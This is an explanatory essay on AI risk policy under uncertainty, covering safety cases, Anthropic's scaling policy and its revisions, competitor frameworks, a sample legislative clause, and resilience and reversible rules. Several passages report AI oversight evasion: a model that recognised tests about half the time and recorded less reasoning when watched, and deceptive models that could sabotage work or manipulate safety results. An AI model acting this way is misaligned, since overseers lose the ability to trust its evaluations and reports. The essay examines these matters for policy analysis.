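Anthropic recommends something similar to the whole industry, under the name "strong argument". For weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. To support this, the developer needs evidence that people cannot easily and reliably get around the model's restrictions, as well as precautions against theft. If the evidence on either point is weak, the argument fails, even when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

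The argument that a model will not sabotage its developer's work has to change as models improve. At first, it may be enough to show that the model lacks the ability. Later, the developer needs evidence that monitoring would catch the sabotage or that the model has no inclination to deceive. If AI eventually does much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, because a deceptive model could have manipulated the results.

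A hypothetical example shows how the two designs handle uncertainty. A test sorts 100 models into three groups, and ten of the 100 would be dangerous without safeguards.

| | Test finds no danger | Inconclusive | Test finds danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 60 | 28 | 2 | 90 |

If a rule requires safeguards only when the test finds danger, five dangerous models reach the public without them, and two harmless models have safeguards they do not need. If the developer may skip safeguards only when the test finds no danger, one dangerous model reaches the public without them, and 30 harmless models have them unnecessarily. The difference comes entirely from the 32 inconclusive results. Uncertainty about those models puts the public at risk under the first rule and burdens the developer and its customers with possibly unnecessary safeguards under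 the second.

One in eight models with inconclusive results (12.5%) is dangerous. That is above the 5% threshold for the cheap measure in the earlier worked example, but far below the 50% threshold for the expensive one. An inconclusive test can therefore justify a cheap safeguard, such as a filter for dangerous questions, without justifying a long halt to development. A rule that triggers both the filter and the halt at the same threshold will be too weak or too strict whenever the evidence is unclear.

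Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, so a regulator who demanded certainty from a safety case would never approve anything. If the regulator accepts less, somebody has to decide how strong the argument must be. Anthropic would leave this decision to third parties, ideally with legal authority over every frontier developer. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who see no way to avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. They would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, though they still want governments to be able to block dangerous models.

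OpenAI's release of its Astra model in 2026 shows what can happen when no rule settles whether a developer may release a model whose safety is uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had been required to make a safety case, the testers' conclusion would have been a reason to hold the model back.

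### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. If a model became capable enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft ready. The company promised to pause development and release if those safeguards were not ready.

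Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require. It expected some later safeguards to be more than any single company could carry out, and hoped that by then the evidence of danger would be clear enough for governments to coordinate a response.

The promise also had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the exception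 was in a footnote and made every commitment conditional in principle. Karnofsky had openly recommended such escape clauses in 2024, so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones.

The policy had some effect on releases. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei delayed the release almost a week for further tests, while competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing a large investment round. The tests suggested that the model was less capable than the team had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful. It was short given how serious the concern was, and a result that took months to obtain would have been a much harder test of the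 policy.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level for its most capable models. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer make a good enough case that they were below the threshold, though it had no proof that they had crossed it. The safeguards included automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights.

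This was the if-then commitment at its best, because the burden of uncertainty fell on a company able to bear it and the public did not have to wait for the laboratory trial to finish. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters. That is its own assessment, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies have since added similar filters.

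### The "zone of ambiguity" and the end of the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. It gave three reasons.

*The thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected.* A model in the "zone of ambiguity" has clearly approached a threshold, but nobody can establish whether it has crossed it. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments. It still added filters to its own products, but the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act. The inconclusive result of the large biology trial supports this explanation.

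*The political climate had turned against regulation.* Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. This was true of Congress, but California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring safety frameworks, which Anthropic counted among the policy's successes. None of these laws required competitors to match the safeguards that Anthropic thought it would need next.

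*One company could not achieve some future safeguards alone.* Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged its highest security level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but any company near the frontier can make it at any time. It also depends on the company's belief that its own presence makes AI safer, which outsiders have little evidence to check.

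Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Any company that judges its own models would have the same incentive, and the temptation to call a result unclear would grow with the severity of the consequences.

They disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies may weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic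 still evaluates its own work. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made without falling behind, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

Critics objected above all that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Some said they had relied on it in deciding how to regard the company or whether to work there. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, agrees that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He maintains that the main aim was always to push companies to prepare safeguards and try out practices that could become law, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause. In his experience, a target works when it is ambitious but achievable, as the filters were. He thinks pausing alone in the present climate would make Anthropic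 look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper supports both sides. He wrote that developers would delay release or development if they needed the time, which a reader could reasonably take as a promise. He also recommended the escape clause and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The critics have the better argument about what Anthropic's policy communicated, because a company that wants credit for a promise should state the exception just as prominently. But Karnofsky's argument about what would have happened is stronger, since no law or contract backed the pledge and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time.

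### The policy after the rewrite

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who seek help with known biological or chemical weapons. It also promises protections at least as strong for new kinds of weapon, which well-funded teams might develop. Its recommendation to the industry goes further and would probably require security that can withstand much stronger attackers.

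Anthropic still promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

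The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. An outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

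The risk reports tell outsiders much more than the old policy did, and Anthropic has to admit in them when it considers a risk high. But publishing an alarming report does not oblige the company to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds such reports revealing when companies write them in good faith, but doubts that a law could prevent a reluctant company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. The law binds the company to that document, which may be less demanding than its advertised policy.

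### How other developers' promises compare

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have published frameworks since Anthropic's first. The promises in them vary in strength. In 2024 OpenAI had one of the clearest, which was to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours treats this as evidence that companies have made allowances for competition in their own rules. OpenAI at least stated its exception in advance, but the exception lets its least careful competitor lower OpenAI's standard.

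Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its release or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests. The second option allowed it to continue releasing or developing the model. It also decided case by case which safeguards each threshold required, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic specified them in advance. Its current framework still leaves the main judgements to the company.

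If each company's promise depends on the others, the companies could make a joint promise, but in the United States that carries a legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight's analysis *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government can remove the risk by imposing the rule itself or by creating an exemption. Anthropic now favours legislation. In November 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block the release, internal use or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. His call partly answers Williams and Freund, who complained in the spring that the company was pushing too little for the regulation its own reasoning required.

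### Do developers move thresholds once they reach them?

Some critics make the broader charge that developers redefine dangerous capabilities whenever their models acquire them. One way to examine this charge is to ask what if-then commitments a careful person would have written some years ago, and whether today's models would have triggered them. The exercise is useful but open to hindsight bias, because people will disagree about what they would have written. Anthropic's record allows a stricter check because the company publishes each change with its date.

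| Change | What had just happened | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: tests at least every six months instead of three | It had finished a round of tests three days late | More time would avoid rushed, poorer tests |
| May 2025: the third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | It activated that level the same month | A minor revision |
| February 2026: it replaces two thresholds for AI research with one, at about the higher level | It had written that it was getting harder to rule out the lower one | Unilateral commitments had become unrealistic, and detailed plans for later levels too rigid |

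The third change is the strongest evidence for the charge. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it liked. It removed the threshold from its policy two weeks later.

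However, Anthropic still did the work that the threshold would have required. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. It has also tightened the policy at times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded states develop weapons, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the right to request outside reviews.

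The company several times loosened a rule just when the rule was about to constrain it. It gave a reasonable explanation each time, so the record doesn't show that it simply discards inconvenient rules. But an outsider cannot tell from the explanations alone whether the company had learned something or was retreating from its commitments. The timing is more informative, because a developer that finds a threshold badly designed can change it for future models and still apply the old wording to the model it is testing.

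### A delay without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

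Amodei called six weeks without pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The effect is small because research continues during the pause, so most of the progress the company would have made still happens. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

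The estimate covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the risk falls even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. It is hard to check whether Anthropic does so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. The blog also found that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but the prospectus did not let outsiders verify the dates.

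An if-then commitment would have specified the standard that the model had to meet, so people could have judged in January whether Anthropic had met it. Still, the delay is evidence that companies sometimes slow down without a binding promise.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this as AI took over more of AI research, the wait would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but comparing them suggests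 that a short wait for every model delays automation more than a longer wait that happens once.

A waiting period also avoids the zone of ambiguity, because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. The company only has to decide whether the model advances the frontier and which research counts as exempt safety work. Those decisions leave some room for evasion, though much less than a judgement about the risk of a biological weapon. The drawback is that the wait also delays harmless models.

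### A sample clause

The clause below is an invented example, and a legislature would have to choose its own numbers. It covers AI help with biological weapons, uses Karnofsky's description of the capability, and treats an inconclusive test as a separate kind of result.

1. **Who has to test.** A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must give an independent evaluator full access to it before the first release, before wide use inside the company, and every three months after that. The regulator may add smaller models that perform similarly.
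2. **The capability.** The model could give a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months at least a 10% chance of making and releasing a biological weapon capable of mass casualties.
3. **The finding.** The regulator chooses the evaluator, and developers pay through a common fund. Within 30 days, the evaluator reports that the model has the capability, that it does not, or that the result is inconclusive. The result is inconclusive if the tests cannot rule the capability out, if the model often recognised that it was in a test, or if the developer withheld access.
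4. **If the model has the capability.** The developer may not release it until the evaluator confirms that skilled testers have failed to obtain dangerous help and that the weights are secure. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer also stops training more capable versions.
5. **If the result is inconclusive.** The developer may release the model with the safeguards in paragraph 4, but may not publish its weights. It may continue training. The evaluator carries out a different kind of test within 90 days. If that test is inconclusive too, the regulator decides within 30 days whether to treat the model as having the capability, and publishes its reasons. The safeguards stay in place until it decides.
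6. **Changes to the threshold.** The regulator may change the definition or the tests, but a change that loosens them does not apply to a model already in training or testing.
7. **Review.** The regulator reviews the clause every year and within 60 days of a serious incident. The clause expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, but safeguards already in force continue for another six months.

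Paragraph 5 would have led to much the same result as Anthropic's decision of May 2025, except that an outsider would have made the finding. Its drawbacks are that filters sometimes block legitimate questions, and that researchers who need the weights of a harmless model would have to wait up to four months after an inconclusive first test, or longer if the regulator ruled against publication. The regulator may also have no better evidence than the evaluator had. A legislature could therefore set a default for inconclusive cases, for example by letting the developer publish the weights only if the regulator finds the capability unlikely.

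## Measures that still help if the forecast was wrong

An if-then commitment protects people only if it names the right capability and the tests can detect it. A government can also prepare for its own mistakes. It can build resilience, which is society's ability to cope with harm from any source, in case it has overlooked a danger. It can also write rules that are easy to correct or repeal, in case some prove unnecessary.

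Resilience and reversibility both reduce the loss from a mistake, but resilience raises the standard of proof for a measure, while reversibility lowers it. In the earlier worked example, a measure that cost 4 and cut the harm from 100 to 20 was worth adopting above a probability of 5%. Suppose a more resilient society would suffer half the harm, with or without the measure. The measure then prevents 40 instead of 80, and the probability needed rises to 10%. A rule that the government can withdraw cheaply needs less proof than one that is expensive to reverse, because a false alarm costs less.

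### Reducing vulnerability without a forecast

Three researchers wrote the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026) with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide proposes that governments rely less on finding the best response by predicting a harm's likelihood and size, and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves. A hospital could do all three without knowing whether its next attacker will use AI. It could replace software with known flaws, separate its medical equipment from its office network, and give somebody the authority to change the plan.

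Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé think AI policymakers can learn much from other fields, and road safety is a good example. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. The response to smoking is less encouraging, since societies took decades to act after people widely understood the danger. One weakness can also undo progress elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

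Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide it by the point at which it acts. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to steal a company's secrets. The company can make its employees' addresses harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy).

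Adaptation then runs as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

The results of each round of the cycle inform the next. For example, a company might send its own staff fake phishing emails, count how many people click on them, and change its training if the number does not fall. The cycle still includes forecasting, but a wrong forecast matters less because the company will check it against results. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep running this cycle. They concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some permanent damage may occur before the second round begins.

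The measures themselves are mostly familiar ones that predate AI:

| What the measure does | Against a biological attack | Against a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resists the harm | Screening orders of synthetic DNA | Regular searches for weaknesses |
| Absorbs it | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups keep essential services running |
| Helps recovery | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Restoring data from offline copies |
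| Adapts society afterwards | Stronger international rules on biosecurity | Incident reports that improve later defences |

There is little evidence on how well most of these measures work against harm from AI. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Funding is also small. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. Companies have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

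RAND (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy and criticises the existing "wait-and-see approach" for failing to strengthen society. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so governments should concentrate on the consequences, for example through insurance. Insurance can compensate a firm for a cyberattack, but it is much less useful after a catastrophe that kills many people or bankrupts the insurer. Insurers also need some idea of the odds to set a price.

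### What screening DNA orders depends on

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and can order it from a specialised company. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The value of screening does not depend on when AI can guide a novice through the work, whether the novice uses a closed or an open-weight model, or whether the developer's safeguards hold. Screening can also stop an attacker who never uses AI.

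It does depend on three other things:

- **Attackers still have to order DNA.** If they could easily make long sequences themselves, they could avoid the check.
- **Screening software still recognises what is dangerous.** CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that future AI tools for biological design could help people develop new pathogens and evade existing safeguards.
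- **The companies that attackers would use take part.** In the United States, screening does not bind the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

The last condition is a gap that a government can close without any forecast about AI. The second condition is a forecast, and a hypothetical example shows how much it matters. Suppose screening costs 1, an attack does harm of 100, and screening prevents a fifth of that harm on average. The table shows how likely an AI-assisted attack would have to be for screening to pay for itself, given the chance of an attack without AI.

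| Chance of an attack without AI | AI-assisted attacks are as easy to stop | Screening prevents only 5% of the harm from AI-assisted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 4% | 1% | 4% |
| 5% or more | No AI risk needed | No AI risk needed |

If the danger that predates AI is large enough, the government should screen orders even if it expects AI to add nothing to it. Otherwise, the case for screening depends on how much danger AI adds and on whether design tools will defeat the screening. To find out whether they can, officials could pay experts to place disguised test orders, then update the software when one gets through.

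The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that many experts believe society can meaningfully reduce biological risk now, although they are unsure when and how AI will increase it. They favour several layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models, because any one layer may fail.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds a project to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Attackers cannot exploit these errors once they are removed, however good AI becomes at finding others.

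### Should resilience come before restrictions on models?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, think policy should favour measures that help even if the forecast was wrong. They made the case in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and competitors can match the best models within months. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, then tighten the controls as training became cheaper. If those controls failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

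Software makers responded to computer worms by improving their testing and updates and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems.

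The argument is also about fairness. Restricting models burdens companies and honest users because of what a few criminals might do. Building resilience avoids that burden, but taxpayers, hospitals and software makers have to pay for protection against a risk that AI companies helped to create.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, and they see real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they are doubtful about what would happen next, because American government is bad at the slow, coordinated work that resilience requires. This also weakens their own proposal, since better defences need action by thousands of organisations, whereas a restriction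 may need only one order to a few companies.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides resilience measures into four groups. It describes three as "no regret" policies, which include early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. The value of the fourth group, which includes open-weight releases and more competition between developers, depends on the forecast. Those measures would help if AI remains a technology that people can control, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall open weights after their release.

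The main objection to putting resilience first is that society cannot absorb every harm. A contagious pathogen could spread around the world before a vaccine existed, and stockpiles would prevent only some of the deaths. Recovery plans would not help after an irreversible loss of control over AI. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that even a limited cyberattack can spread through connected systems and disrupt essential services. Defensive AI may also help attackers, because they can use the same tools to find flaws.

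In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, the dangers of today's frontier models will eventually come from open models on ordinary consumer hardware. This prediction supports intervening before such models spread, but also building defences that will still work after they do.

Whether resilience or restriction should come first therefore depends on the harm. For fraud and most cyberattacks, where victims can recover and defenders can learn, resilience should come first. For a pandemic pathogen, a government needs both, and a restriction is most useful if defenders use the extra time to prepare. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, so a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its systems will not be ready in time if it starts when the restriction does. For loss of control, resilience to smaller failures is useful, but it cannot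 replace prevention.

### Rules that somebody can correct

Restrictions will sometimes be mistaken too. NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook* reports that Bo Li of the International Monetary Fund advised governments in April 2026 not to "lock your policy into one view" of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. He was speaking mainly about economic policy, but the advice applies equally to safety rules. Legislatures can follow it in several ways, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

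| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule continues | Officials may write a report that changes nothing |
| Sunset clause, which sets an expiry date | The rule ends | A useful protection may lapse because of political deadlock |
| Power for a regulator to amend a threshold | The old threshold stays | Unelected officials make important choices under pressure from companies |
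| Pilot scheme | The rule covers only the participants | A small trial will probably not show whether the rule prevents rare disasters |

A sunset clause suits a burdensome restriction, because the legislature has to justify the restriction again to keep it. A review date is safer for a protection that imposes little burden, such as incident reporting, because an accidental lapse would do more harm than an unnecessary year of paperwork. The choice also depends on the legislature's ability to agree. The US Congress had still not agreed on an AI law by December 2026, so a federal rule with an expiry date could easily lapse without anyone deciding it was wrong.

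Governments can correct rules without any of these devices, but doing so may take a long fight. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

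Executive orders are much quicker to reverse than legislation. In 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Claude Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model because of cyber risks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June, according to Lawfare. Speed is an advantage when evidence changes fast. But an administration that doesn't need the legislature can also impose and remove rules for reasons unrelated to evidence, and companies cannot plan around such changes.

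### Can a compute threshold keep up?

Thresholds based on training compute are a good test of whether early rules can adapt, because they go wrong in two opposite directions. One is that a fixed threshold covers more and more developers as computing power gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A threshold set at GPT-3's level in 2020 would have covered all of them, and might eventually have covered private individuals.

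A capable model may also stay below the threshold, because developers learn to do more with less training and with extra computing when the model is used. Raising the threshold would exempt small developers but miss more of these models, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number would correct both errors, so whoever can amend a threshold should also be able to change what it measures.

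The European Union has given its officials more power than California has to change which AI models its rules cover. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change that figure without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Developers can argue that a model above the figure does not pose such risk. California's SB 53 leaves any change to the legislature.

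Bernardi and colleagues suggest that limits based on relative performance may remain workable for longer. A law could cover only the ten most capable models, for instance, so that it always applied to a small number of developers. But a model does not become harmless when ten better ones overtake it. A relative limit is therefore much more useful for deciding who must test new capabilities first than for deciding when a known danger has passed.

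### The postponement of the EU AI Act

The EU has already amended the AI Act once, before its central duties for "high-risk" systems took effect. These duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into other regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the EU published it as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first old deadline.

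| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of another product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The EU set a deadline for complying with its rules on high-risk AI systems without knowing when the technical standards and guidelines for meeting them would be ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the deadline was later postponed, partly so that companies would have this guidance before they have to comply. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates.

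The amendment loosened one part of an early AI law and tightened another. It added two prohibited practices, according to the law firm Heuking (2026), and expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act kept its basic approach of matching duties to risk, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

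This is encouraging but limited evidence that such a law need not become entrenched. The correction took about eight months from proposal to effect, long enough for an indicator that doubles every four months to quadruple. It mainly changed dates, which is easier than removing a duty that companies and officials have organised themselves around. Because nobody had yet applied the high-risk duties, legislators learned that the timetable was wrong, but not whether the duties prevent harm.

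### When companies wait a rule out

When rules are easy to reverse, people may stop preparing for them. A company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from meeting that date, while one that had counted on a delay benefited. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in regulation, but a company may still expect the next deadline to move.

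Suppose complying with a rule costs a company 10 if it starts early and 16 if it waits and has to rush, but waiting costs nothing if the rule lapses first. If the company thinks the chance of a lapse is r, waiting costs 16 × (1 − r) on average, which is less than 10 when r is above 37.5%. If penalties raised the cost of being late to 40, waiting would be cheaper only if r were above 75%. A postponement saves the company less than a lapse would, but each postponement makes another seem more likely.

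A country planning a similar law may also wait to see whether the first one survives, and a regulator may hesitate to hire specialists for a programme that could end in three years. If most companies delay compliance until the renewal decision, legislators will have almost no evidence of the rule's effects, and may extend or drop it for the same reasons they had at the start.

Legislators can reduce uncertainty for companies by deciding whether to renew a rule a year before it expires. They can make cheap duties such as record-keeping permanent and put an expiry date only on the costly ones. They can also state in advance what would justify a postponement. For example, a law could provide that a duty begins 12 months after the technical standards appear, and no later than a fixed date. Companies would then have a reason to follow the progress of the standards instead of the politics, though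 the fixed date would still cause trouble if the standards were not ready by then.
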